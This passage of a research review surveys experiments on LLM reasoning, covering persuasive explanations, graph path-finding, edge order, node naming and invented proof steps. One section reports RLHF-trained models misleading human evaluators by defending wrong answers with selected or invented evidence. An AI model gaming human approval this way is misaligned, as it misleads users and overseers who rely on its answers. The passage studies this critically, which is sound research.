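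Participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The team measured how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored about 0.6 after reading ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

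A second experiment varied how sure the model sounded and how much it explained. Its responses opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanation was long, short or missing, which left only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People trusted answers more when the model sounded sure. They also trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least.

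Longer explanations did not help readers judge whether an answer was right. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test somewhat favoured no difference. So longer explanations made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers.

This result comes close to the control that Ajwani and colleagues lacked, and it casts some doubt on their interpretation. If an explanation raises confidence in any answer, a higher rating for a wrong answer doesn't show that the text is especially misleading. The 2024 experiment would need explanations of right answers to show whether those raise ratings just as much. But a longer explanation contains more arguments as well as more words, and Steyvers and colleagues did not separate the two.

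When Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's judgements became more accurate. The 2024 prompts demanded confidence and forbade any mention that another option was possible, which ruled out the language that would have warned readers.

### Questions that readers can't check

The most recent of these experiments tested a wider range of persuasive styles. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 MMLU questions each, with an AI system's answer to each question and an explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

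When people named the explanation as their reason, which was in about 65% of cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. This comparison leaves out anyone who spotted a mistake from their own knowledge, because they would have named that knowledge instead. Among people who relied on what they knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Over all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so readers noticed some of the errors, but not many.

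How many wrong answers people noticed depended heavily on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. In mathematics and logic, trust was about a point lower for wrong answers, and the gap was even larger in politics and history. In biology and medicine, trust was higher for wrong answers, at 5.10 against 4.76 for right ones.

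People may catch a false step when they can follow the argument, and rely on how expert it sounds when they can't. They may also have already known more about some subjects. Fan and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their design can't separate them. It also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers alone. Before anyone saw the explanations, the team removed those that a language model had rated least trustworthy, which would tend to raise trust in the wrong answers.

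Fan and colleagues also compared styles of argument. Explanations did best with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, and worse with flattery or emotional language. Their ranking of exact combinations is less reliable. Seven modes of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats make 126 combinations, with only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some combinations will rank highly by chance.

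In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo found appeals to authority in at most 5% of explanations. If this result and the finding about citations both hold, the 2024 models rarely used one of the most effective ways to win trust, and their explanations were less misleading than they could have been.

### Training for approval

In the 2024 study, the models argued for wrong answers because they were prompted to. That doesn't explain why they are good at it, or why models also write convincing explanations for their own mistakes. The way developers train chatbots may be one cause.

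In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, both get the same reward, and becoming more convincing raises the chatbot's score as much as becoming more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers had more confidence in answers that were long and sounded sure, which suggests that such training might favour these answers.

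Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model went through this kind of training. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. After the training, people judged more answers correct, although the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 points for the programs. On the passages, the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, much like the selective evidence in the 2024 explanations.

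Critics who examined the code have since argued that bugs in the training set-up may account for much of this effect. The people checking also had a time limit, and might have caught more of the errors with longer to look. Training for approval is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of convincing mistakes. The other experiments with readers can't show whether it is the cause, because none compared the same model before and after such training.

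## How graph size and wording change path-finding

The 2024 argument depends on models failing to find paths in small graphs with meaningless names. Researchers have since tested newer models on much larger graphs, which shows whether the failures still occur. Other experiments describe the same graph in different words, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from wording.

### Lookahead

The number of nodes in a graph poorly predicts how hard a path is to find. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to know which first step leads to the goal. The search stops when it reaches the goal, or earlier if every node in the latest round was reached through the same first step.

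In a chain of 500 nodes with the start at one end and the goal at the other, the start has only one neighbour, so a single round is enough to determine the first step. The lookahead is 1, however long the chain is.

The 2024 test used a star graph, in which several branches of equal length leave one central node and never meet. Suppose a star has three branches of four edges each, and the goal is at the end of the second. Each of the first three rounds reaches one new node on every branch. All three first steps therefore remain possible until the fourth round reaches the goal, so the lookahead is 4. If the two wrong branches had only two edges each, the third round would find no more nodes on them, and the lookahead would be 3. When the branches are equal in length, the lookahead is always the full length of a branch, the maximum for a goal at that distance.

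A searcher needs lookahead only when working forwards towards a particular goal. In a star graph, a model could avoid choosing between branches by working backwards from the goal. If a test accepts any endpoint except the one already given, the model can take any unused branch, so its first step needs no lookahead.

### Why large graphs can be easy

NLGraph, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is a collection of graph problems written as text. One of its tasks asks whether a path joins two nodes, and the hard version uses graphs of at least 26 nodes. Rameshkumar and colleagues list the original scores of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. It got 63% of the hard problems right with no examples or special instructions. Its best score was 83%, when it wrote several chains of thought for each problem and the most common answer counted. Guessing would get about half right, because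 every answer is yes or no.

Rameshkumar and colleagues gave the hard problems to four newer models and asked for the whole path. The two non-reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, found it in 75% and 79% of cases. DeepSeek's R1, which is V3 with further training for reasoning, scored 96%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 99%.

These scores look like mastery, but the graphs are shallow. In a random graph with N nodes, where each pair has probability p of being joined by an edge, the average distance between two nodes is roughly

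(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The smallest values in the hard set are N = 26 and p = 0.3, which give (3.258 − 0.577) / 2.054 + 0.5, or about 1.8. Larger values of either give a shorter distance. Lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, so the expected lookahead is at most about 1.8 as well. With these values each node has seven or eight neighbours on average, and any two nodes are very likely to share one.

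A direct count in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) supports this. Of the 340 connected pairs in NLGraph's hard set, 163 are neighbours, 152 are two edges apart, and only 25 are further apart. The formula can't describe the set exactly, because Dai and colleagues also counted 340 pairs with no path between them, and random graphs this dense almost never fall into separate pieces. The two papers also give different sizes for the hard set, 680 problems in Dai and colleagues' paper and 7,770 graphs in the other. But on either account, a model can solve most of the connected problems by spotting a direct edge or a shared neighbour.

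### Where reasoning models fail

To test path-finding in deeper graphs, Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD. Its 2,220 problems include graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, in which 2, 4, 8 or 16 edges leave the start but only one path leads to the goal. The team shuffled the node numbers so that they gave no hint about which nodes were connected, and counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote out a valid path.

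All the models did well at first, but their accuracy dropped abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. The reasoning models handled longer lookaheads than GPT-4o and V3, but their accuracy fell at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and sooner when more branches left the start. Cost limited the tests of o3, the most capable model in the study, to lookaheads of 300 and 512. It scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. Each setting had about ten problems, so 10% may mean that o3 solved only one.

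The team also turned the same graphs into sentences. Each node became a made-up property and each edge a rule, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi." Given that a person had one property, the model had to prove that they had another. It only needed to give the next step of the proof, which ought to be easier than writing the whole path. Even so, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at much smaller lookaheads, around 16 to 32. It then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, which is what guessing would produce.

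The problems were harder when written as sentences instead of pairs of numbers, but the experiment can't show why, because the sentences were both longer and more varied in phrasing, with eight patterns such as "Given name is X then name is Y". The properties were also nonsense words, so the result doesn't show how models would do with sentences about familiar things such as lamps and wiring.

### Small mistakes in long searches

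GPT-4o and V3 reached their output limits on some problems, which may explain some of their failures. The reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, seldom did, and they tended to write less as the lookahead became very large.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read some of R1's chains of thought, which are open to inspection, from problems with a lookahead of at least 300. They sampled 20 in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of these, R1 had overlooked an edge it needed partway along the route. In the other five, it had missed one of the edges leaving the start and so ignored a whole branch. It then followed the wrong branch correctly until that branch ended. When R1 returned a false path instead, it had usually also invented an edge.

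These are mostly mistakes in finding an item in a long list. R1 treated the task as a search and generally followed the edges it found. Even a low rate of lookup mistakes can cause a steep drop in accuracy. If a model finds the right edge 99.5% of the time, it will get all ten of ten lookups right in 95% of attempts, all 100 of 100 in 61%, and all 800 of 800 in only 2%. With eight branches, a lookahead of 100 can require about 800 lookups, which would explain why accuracy collapses sooner with more branches. Lookup mistakes would not explain why the models write less on the hardest problems, where they seem to stop searching too early.

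Chains are a useful check because they require no choice between branches. The models did much better on them than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed when the chains were very long and the edges were jumbled. All the models were nearly perfect when the edges appeared in path order. Both versions had the same edges, so the difference must come from having to find each edge in the text.

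Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude more broadly that reasoning models can't generalise beyond the complexity of the examples they learned from. That may be true, but the team couldn't examine the models' training data to check how complex those examples were. The scores also measure only what a model can do by writing out its search. A model allowed to run code could solve the number version with a short breadth-first search program.

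### How deep real problems go

How much the collapse matters in practice depends on how often people need such long searches. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead between nodes in several large real graphs. In ogbl-wikikg2, a large knowledge graph, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all pairs are below the range where the reasoning models failed. The number of branches is a bigger problem, because some nodes in real graphs have thousands of outgoing edges, compared with at most 16 in DeepRD.

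Many questions that people ask will involve even shorter paths than those between pairs of nodes in a database. The commonsense questions in the 2024 study, for example, came from single edges in ConceptNet.

Mathematical proofs come closer to the limit. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real proofs, half have up to about 16 lines and three quarters have up to about 32. The reasoning models collapsed in this range on the sentence problems. But a proof's length is only a rough measure of lookahead, because a reader may not need line 30 to see why line 5 is there.

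The team also changed one line in each of a sample of these proofs and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer. Faults already in the proofs may explain part of the drop, because the models also reported errors in unchanged proofs, and the collection contains some faulty text.

### Which 2024 findings are out of date

The 2024 finding that most language models fail to find paths in graphs the size of a short explanation doesn't apply to reasoning models. R1 and o3-mini handled lookaheads far larger than any in an explanation of a few sentences. Because the node numbers were shuffled, they can't have relied on a naming pattern, as many of the 2024 models seem to have done.

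DeepRD's smaller problems require the same skill as the alternative-path test, in which a model has to find a path to a different endpoint, although DeepRD doesn't repeat that test. Several branches leave the start, only one leads to the required endpoint, and the names don't show which. A model that can solve these problems should be able to solve the 2024 graphs.

For such models, the third premise of the 2024 argument, that models fail at graphs of this size, is false.

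As in the 2024 results, accuracy fell as graphs grew for every model in DeepRD. Only the graph size at which this happens has changed. The newest models in the study date from April and May 2025, so its exact limits apply to models from that time. The 2024 results still better describe models that answer without a long chain of thought. GPT-4o, for example, missed a quarter of NLGraph's hard paths, although most of them had only one or two edges.

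### The same edges in a different order

The jumbled chains are an extreme example of an effect that also appears in small graphs. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same graphs with the edges listed in five orders. One was random, one listed edges as a breadth-first search would meet them, and one followed a depth-first search, which goes as far as it can along one route before turning back. The other two put the edges of the most central nodes first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five styles of prompt.

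| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a path exists | 78 | 89 | 85 |
| Give the shortest path | 30 | 51 | 45 |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 32 | 43 | 52 |
| Put nodes in an order that respects every edge's direction | 47 | 55 | 63 |

The full results cover five tasks of this kind, four systematic orders and five styles of prompt, and the systematic order beat the random one in all 100 comparisons. The searches that produced the lists started from random nodes, so the lists did not just begin with the answer. Some orders still resemble some answers, however. A depth-first list contains long stretches in which each edge starts where the last one ended, which may be why it helped most with visiting every node.

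Ge and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models keep track of position in a text, but they don't test this. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a random order would probably hurt newer models less in graphs this small. The chains in DeepRD show that the effect was still present in 2025, at least in long lists.

Reordering a graph's edges changes none of the names or words, so edge order is not a lexical cue. A model can therefore fail because of how a problem is written, even if it didn't rely on word meanings or a pattern in the names. The 2024 study explains failures on graphs by contrasting structure with lexical cues, which leaves out the possibility that a model can't reliably find what it needs in the text.

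Another result from Dai and colleagues supports this. They asked GPT-4 to turn a list of edges into a list of each node's neighbours, which requires no search and almost no reasoning. For graphs with 16 to 25 nodes, half of its lists contained a mistake. When it only had to repeat the list of edges, 8% of its lists contained a mistake.

### New names for the same nodes

In the 2024 test, most models' scores fell to zero when random characters replaced names that followed a pattern. Dai and colleagues also changed only the nodes' names, but found a much smaller effect. They tested GPT-4 on graphs whose nodes were numbered in order, given random numbers up to 10,000, or named with random five-character strings. They counted an answer as fully right if it gave a valid path or correctly stated that there was none. With lists of edges, 83% of GPT-4's answers were fully right for ordered numbers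 and 76% for either kind of random name. With lists of neighbours, the figure fell from 78% to about 70%.

On the longest paths, which had five edges, GPT-4 did as well with random strings as with ordered numbers, finding 88% of the paths from lists of edges in both cases. With random numbers it found 70%, but each figure comes from 50 problems, so the gap is nine paths.

The two studies' results probably differ because the original node names carried different amounts of information. In the 2024 graphs, a name such as "2_1" showed which branch a node belonged to, while ordered numbers reveal much less. Dai and colleagues suggest that ordered numbers help because most descriptions of graphs use them, which makes them familiar from training.

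The numbers may also have revealed some of the edges, though. The paper prints two graphs from its experiment on rewriting lists, and in both, an edge joins each node to the one with the next number (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on). If some of the path-finding graphs share this feature, a model could guess an edge from the numbers alone. Part of the small advantage of ordered numbers would then have the same source as the large advantage of patterned names in 2024.

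Neither experiment gives the nodes meaningful names. Dai and colleagues compared meaningful and meaningless names using parts of WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, such as a wig being a kind of hairpiece. They gave GPT-4 each graph once with the real words and once with strings of digits, and asked it to say whether a path led from one node to another and, if so, to write the path out. This comes close to the direct test that the 2024 study lacked.

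| Shortest path | Right yes/no answer, digits | Right yes/no answer, words | Valid path, digits | Valid path, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 100% | 100% | 64% | 97% |
| 2 edges | 100% | 100% | 65% | 81% |
| 3 edges | 98% | 100% | 48% | 53% |
| 4 edges | 78% | 95% | 12% | 33% |
| 5 or more edges | 65% | 92% | 0% | 5% |
| Only in the reverse direction | 18% | 8% | – | – |

These figures are for lists of edges. Words helped GPT-4 find valid paths, most of all between direct neighbours. It may have remembered some of the relations from training and not needed the list. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that models tend to do better with realistic content.

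GPT-4 was also more likely to say that a path existed when the graph used words instead of digits. For the most distant pairs, its yes/no accuracy rose from 65% to 92%, but it hardly ever gave a valid path. In the last row, the correct answer was "no" because a path existed only in the opposite direction. GPT-4 gave that answer even less often with words than with digits. Much of its improvement on distant pairs may therefore come from a stronger tendency to say "yes" when two words seem related.

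With words, GPT-4 usually gave the right verdict about distant pairs but supported it with an invalid path, so a reader who checked only the verdict would think it had reasoned well. On the short paths, a test with digits alone would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do with words. The 2024 argument depends on success with sentences carrying over to symbols, which often did not happen here.

### Names that point to the wrong answer

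The meaning of the words mostly helped in WordNet, but familiar names can also mislead a model. *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with a set of questions called EUREQA. One question asks for a producer of the film *Gardener of Eden* who also acted in *J. Edgar*. ChatGPT correctly answered Leonardo DiCaprio, but it also nearly always produced his name when the prompt contained only the two titles and the word "actor", so the correct answer doesn't prove that it checked both conditions.

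The team then replaced *J. Edgar* with a placeholder, "Film A", and a description that let a reader work out the film. The description contained another placeholder with its own description. ChatGPT now answered Adam Sandler. The team suspects that "Eden" led ChatGPT to "Adam", which is also the name of the film's writer and its main character.

Every EUREQA question has this form, with one to five layers. In each layer, a fact and a link to the next layer together identify one person or thing. Only the last person or thing in the chain is named, so the intended solution starts there and works back to the answer, much like tracing a path back from the goal. The facts come from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia.

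With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 76% of the one-layer questions correctly. For questions with two to five layers, its score stayed between 62% and 64%. ChatGPT fell from 53% with one layer to 39% with five, and Google's Gemini Pro from 49% to 22%.

GPT-4's score stayed nearly constant as layers were added, but it should have fallen if the model worked through every layer. With a 76% chance of getting each layer right, GPT-4 would get all five right only about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues also used a program that represents text as numbers to measure how similar the names in a question were to the answer. GPT-4 did better when the similarity was higher, and at the same level of similarity the number of layers made little difference. The team concludes that GPT-4 relied on associations between names and did not follow the chain.

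Some of the evidence for this could be explained in other ways. Names closely associated with an answer may belong to better-known facts, which GPT-4 would be more likely to know. The team had filtered the questions by asking ChatGPT whether each statement was true, but agreeing with a statement is easier than recalling it. A better check gave GPT-4 lists of candidates from the database that always included the right one. Its score on five-layer questions stayed at 62%, so missing knowledge was probably not the main problem. The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response.

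GPT-4 scored 82% on an easier set of five-layer questions, where a single fact is enough to identify the person or thing in each layer. Li and colleagues also attribute this score to shortcuts. For example, a layer might say that someone's father is Sean Connery, and the database lists only one child of his, Jason. A solver who uses that fact and ignores the rest of the chain is still reasoning validly, so the higher score isn't evidence against deduction.

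The comparison with people is also uneven. Two doctoral students in computer science averaged 95% on 50 of the hardest questions, but they could search the database as they worked. GPT-4 had to rely on memory or, in one experiment, on lists of candidates the team gave it.

The team read 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers, and in 16 of them the model had filled an intermediate step with something plausible but false. In one, GPT-4 identified the founder of a rocket company as Elon Musk when the facts pointed to Jeff Bezos, so the later steps started from the wrong person. The wording caused this error, since the phrase suggests Musk regardless of the rest of the question. The resulting chain still reads well, because a reader who doesn't check that step will find Musk as believable as Bezos.

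These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. They support the idea that associations misled GPT-4 in multi-step questions, but they can't show that the same is true of reasoning models.

### False arithmetic in familiar stories

If models relied only on wording, a rule learned in one form should not carry over to problems in another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* by teaching models false arithmetic. In one version, the answer to every addition was too large by a fixed amount, such as 3, so that 4 + 6 made 13. About 3,000 examples were enough to teach the simpler rules. The training contained only bare sums, written in symbols or in words such as "plus".

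The team then gave the models ordinary word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has if he starts with four and buys six more. The models, fairly small ones from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Microsoft, often applied the false rule and gave the answer it required. A model that had memorised answers to such problems would have answered ten.

The models still applied the new rules when trained to answer without intermediate steps. The team trained them this way because it had noticed in early trials that a model might first write "4 + 6 =" and then complete a sum of the kind it had just learned. The team treated this as a lexical cue.

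Another version of the experiment changed the meaning of the digits, so that a written 2 stood for 1, a written 3 for 2 and so on. The models generally scored over 80% on word problems in this version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do this by translating the digits in any text, without understanding the problem. The version with altered operations is better evidence, because the model has to recognise whether a word problem requires addition or multiplication before it can apply the right false rule.

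More complicated rules were harder to apply. For the rule a + b = a² + b, a Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was 20 percentage points less accurate on word problems than on bare sums. The gap was 62 points for a Llama model with three billion parameters. A model could also learn the sums without learning to use them elsewhere. When the team kept most of a model's later layers fixed during training, the model still mastered the sums but did very badly on the word problems.

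Models that read images could also apply the false rules to pictures of sums. Qwen2-VL solved 91.5% of them under these rules, compared with 96% under normal arithmetic. LLaVA-NeXT solved 58%, down from 73%.

These results are hard to explain by memory, because ordinary text almost never follows the false rules. But lexical cues may have helped. A phrase like "buys six more" signals addition, and the team generated its word problems from a few templates for each operation. The models may have used such phrases to choose the operation and then applied the new rule to the numbers, which would still be reasoning with a rule. The problems also need only one operation, so they don't test whether a model can choose a first step by looking several steps ahead.

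The published version of the study, from November 2025, comes closer to testing deduction. Chen and colleagues added logical formulas that contradict correct principles. They report that models applied the false logic to reasoning problems in ordinary language.

This evidence counts against the idea that models depend on wording alone, but it also somewhat supports the 2024 argument. If a model uses the same internal process for bare symbols and for stories, failure with symbols is better evidence that it will fail with sentences. Chen and colleagues showed that rules can carry over from symbols to sentences. The 2024 argument depends on failures carrying over too, and GPT-4's results on WordNet suggest that they do so less reliably, at least when a model already knows something about the words.

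## Finding several routes, and inventing missing steps

Most path-finding tests accept a single valid path. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models a set of statements and a conclusion and requires them to write out every valid way of deriving the conclusion.

This differs from the 2024 task, which required a path to another answer. In the lamp example, suppose the bulb has failed and the wiring is sound. One route to "the bulb has failed" is showing that the bulb stays dark in another lamp, and a second is seeing a snapped filament inside it. Both routes are valid, but no valid route from true statements leads to "the wiring has failed".

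LogicGraph therefore can't show how well a model argues for a wrong answer, but it shows what models write when they have to reach a given conclusion and can't find the steps.

### Three ways into a vault

The team's introductory example has seven statements, P1 to P7, and the conclusion "Emma can enter the Vault". Emma can get in with a PIN, which requires P1, P4 and P6; with her fingerprint, which requires P2, P5 and P6; or with a security escort, which requires only P3 and P7.

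The set {P3, P7} is a minimal support for the conclusion, because the two statements together prove it and neither is enough without the other. In symbols, a set S of the given statements is a minimal support for a goal G if

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every S′ ⊊ S,

where ⊢ means "proves" and S′ is any set made by leaving something out of S. Adding P1 to the escort route still gives a proof, but P1 does no work there, so the longer version doesn't count as another route. P6 is essential for the PIN and the fingerprint and irrelevant to the escort. A model therefore can't simply discard the useless statements at the start, because a statement that is useless for one route may be essential for another.

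*HOLogicBench* (2026), another test of logical reasoning, also uses sets of minimal derivations, because marking answers against a single reference derivation can penalise valid alternatives. Its 1,379 problems have an average of 192 reasoning paths each.

Wu and colleagues built their problems backwards so that they would know every derivation in advance. A program started with a conclusion, Q, and used a basic form of argument to create premises for it, such as "if P then Q" and "P". It then created premises for those premises in the same way, until the chain was long enough. To add another route, the program returned to an intermediate conclusion and built a second set of premises for it. New premises got new symbols so that routes could not join by accident. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then turned the symbols into a story about a subject such as crop research or a tournament.

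Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs, checked that each step followed, that the conclusion could be derived and that the premises didn't contradict one another. The team kept 900 problems with 2 to 19 derivations each and an average depth of 6.01. They divided these equally into small problems (2 to 4 derivations), medium ones (5 to 7) and large ones (8 or more).

Prover9 also checked the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translated each step a model wrote into a formula, and Prover9 tested whether it followed from the statements the model had cited. The verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.80% of steps and 95.22% of whole proofs, but the experts were four of the paper's authors, so they were not independent. Language models that judged the proofs directly, with reference derivations, agreed with the experts on only 71% to 84% of proofs.

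### Finding one derivation and finding all of them

The table gives percentages for nine of the 16 models and settings the team tested. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Found at least one, small | Found at least one, large | Valid share of derivations offered | Share of derivations found, small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 97 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 48 |
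| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 92 | 73 | 61 | 53 | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 85 | 95 | 77 | 59 | 45 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 82 | 93 | 77 | 54 | 39 | 26 |
| o3 | 54 | 66 | 51 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 57 | 64 | 52 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 56 | 36 | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31 | 30 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Almost every model found at least one route more often on large problems than on small ones, presumably because one is easier to find when there are many. But the share of routes found was lower on large problems. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, found at least one route for 97% of large problems but fewer than half of the routes they contained.

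The falling shares make the models look worse than they are, because large problems have more derivations to find. Gemini 3 Pro's 70% on small problems comes to at most 2.8 derivations per problem, while its 48% on large ones comes to at least 3.9, so it found more derivations on the large problems. The same calculation for o3 gives at most 1.1 on small problems and at least 0.9 on large ones, so the number it found may hardly have changed.

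One of Wu and colleagues' problems, about a study of drought-resistant wheat, has four derivations. Gemini 3 Pro found three of them. OpenAI's o3 offered several solutions, but they were all the same derivation in different words. This supports the idea that some models repeat a route when asked for a new one. Wu and colleagues conclude that models commit early to one route and fail to explore the others, but their test scores only finished answers, so it can't show how early a model stopped looking.

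Some of the missed derivations were also minor variations on others. The team grouped derivations that share intermediate inferences into families, and Gemini 3 Pro found 79% of the families, compared with 60% of the individual derivations. The team doesn't report how many derivations people find. Many people would probably stop after one or two, especially when the derivations include statements as awkward as "Provided that achieving the crop yield milestone does not result in study completion...".

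### Steps that force a connection

Most models gave many invalid derivations. Gemini 3 Pro got 10% of its derivations wrong, o3 about half and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly two thirds.

The non-thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B offered six derivations for the wheat problem, and only two were valid. In one invalid two-step derivation, the model first noted that the research team does its fieldwork in either spring or summer. It then cited the rule that a team doing its fieldwork in summer completes the study, and concluded that the team completes the study.

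That covers summer but not spring. The problem includes two statements that together cover spring: the team has advanced sensors, and a team with such sensors completes the study if it does its fieldwork in spring. The argument would have been valid with those statements, but the model left them out and drew the required conclusion from the summer case alone.

Wu and colleagues sorted failed steps into six types. In three, the model misread the problem by misunderstanding a statement, ignoring one or making one up. The other three were reasoning errors, in which the conclusion didn't follow, the rule didn't apply or the premises were incomplete. Reasoning errors were much more common, especially conclusions that didn't follow and incomplete premises. The team calls these failures "result-oriented" because the models tended to write unsupported intermediate statements or skip over gaps to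 reach the conclusion they had been given.

The comparison between reasoning errors and reading errors is partly a product of the method. A language model chose the labels, and its prompt required a reasoning error for every failed step but made the reading error optional, so reasoning errors had to be at least as common as reading errors. The high agreement with experts was on whether steps were valid, not on which label they received.

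All 900 LogicGraph problems had a valid chain of steps, yet the team writes that models invent steps when no valid chain is available. The prompt told models to say so if they found no valid derivation, but that answer would always have been wrong. A better test of fabrication would include conclusions that don't follow, and count how often a model writes a proof anyway. Such a test would also be closer to the case where a model explains a wrong answer.

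### Edges that were not in the graph

A model's inventions are easier to spot when the problem lists all the facts. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, used graph colouring, in which a model must colour each node so that no two linked nodes match. Suppose a graph has three nodes, X, Y and Z, with edges X–Y and Y–Z. Two colours are enough, because X and Z can both be red and Y blue. If a model wrongly adds the edge X–Z, it will reason correctly from that edge that all three nodes need different colours, and conclude that two colours can't work.

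The main experiment tested only reasoning models, using 500 graphs with eight nodes. With four colours, 306 of the graphs could be coloured and the other 194 could not. Each model received every graph five times as a mathematical problem and five times as a story about a party where friends don't want to wear the same colour of shirt.

Most of the models' errors were false claims that a graph could not be coloured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers for more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the party version. At their highest settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical version.

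Heyman and Zylberberg then searched the responses for edges that weren't in the prompt. For each false answer of "impossible", they checked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had been real. That was true of 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false claims in the mathematical version and 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 in the party version, but only 17 of Grok 3 Mini's 143 at its low setting in the mathematical version. Invented edges could therefore explain most of some models' false claims but only a small part of others'. The search probably missed some invented edges. Gemini's chain of thought was hidden, so they could search only the explanation given with its answer.

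The models most often invented an edge between the last two nodes. In the mathematical version, where the nodes were numbered from 0 to 7, these were 6 and 7. In the party version, they were George and Heather, the last two people in the alphabetical list. The graphs were random, so nothing in them favoured these pairs.

An invented edge in a chain of thought may not have caused the wrong answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that didn't rely on reading explanations. They made a set of 400 colourable graphs with many edges, and a second set of 400 in which adding the missing edge between nodes 6 and 7 would make the graph impossible to colour. If models tend to add that edge, they should falsely claim that a graph can't be coloured more often in the second set. Almost every model did so in both versions, which is good evidence that invented edges cause errors. However, the two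 sets contained different graphs, and the second may have been harder for other reasons. A cleaner test would use the same graphs with the nodes renumbered so that the missing edge was between 0 and 1.

The models made similar errors on larger graphs. On graphs with 12 nodes and six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at their highest settings made errors in at most a few per cent of cases. Most of their false claims included invented edges and would have been true if those edges had existed. The exception was Grok 3 Mini in the mathematical version, where this applied to nine of its 24 false claims.

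It is unclear why models add these edges. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may not properly separate the facts in the prompt from less reliable statements in their own chain of thought. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) describes a related error, in which a model receives links from John to Kim and from Kim to Scott but states a direct link from John to Scott. The paper attributes such shortcuts to paths that appear very often in training. That may explain some skipped steps, but it doesn't easily explain why models add a friendship between George and Heather more often than one between Alice and Bob.

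Earlier tests had found invented links too. CogEval, a set of planning tests from 2023, included detours around blocked routes, and models sometimes proposed moves between unconnected places. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but the map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and the routes often failed after a forced detour.

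### Steps that the same model rejects

The graph-colouring results are from models of 2024 and 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. In the harder proof-writing task, each inference consists of a new statement, the word "from" and up to five earlier statements. A program checks whether the new statement follows from the earlier ones.

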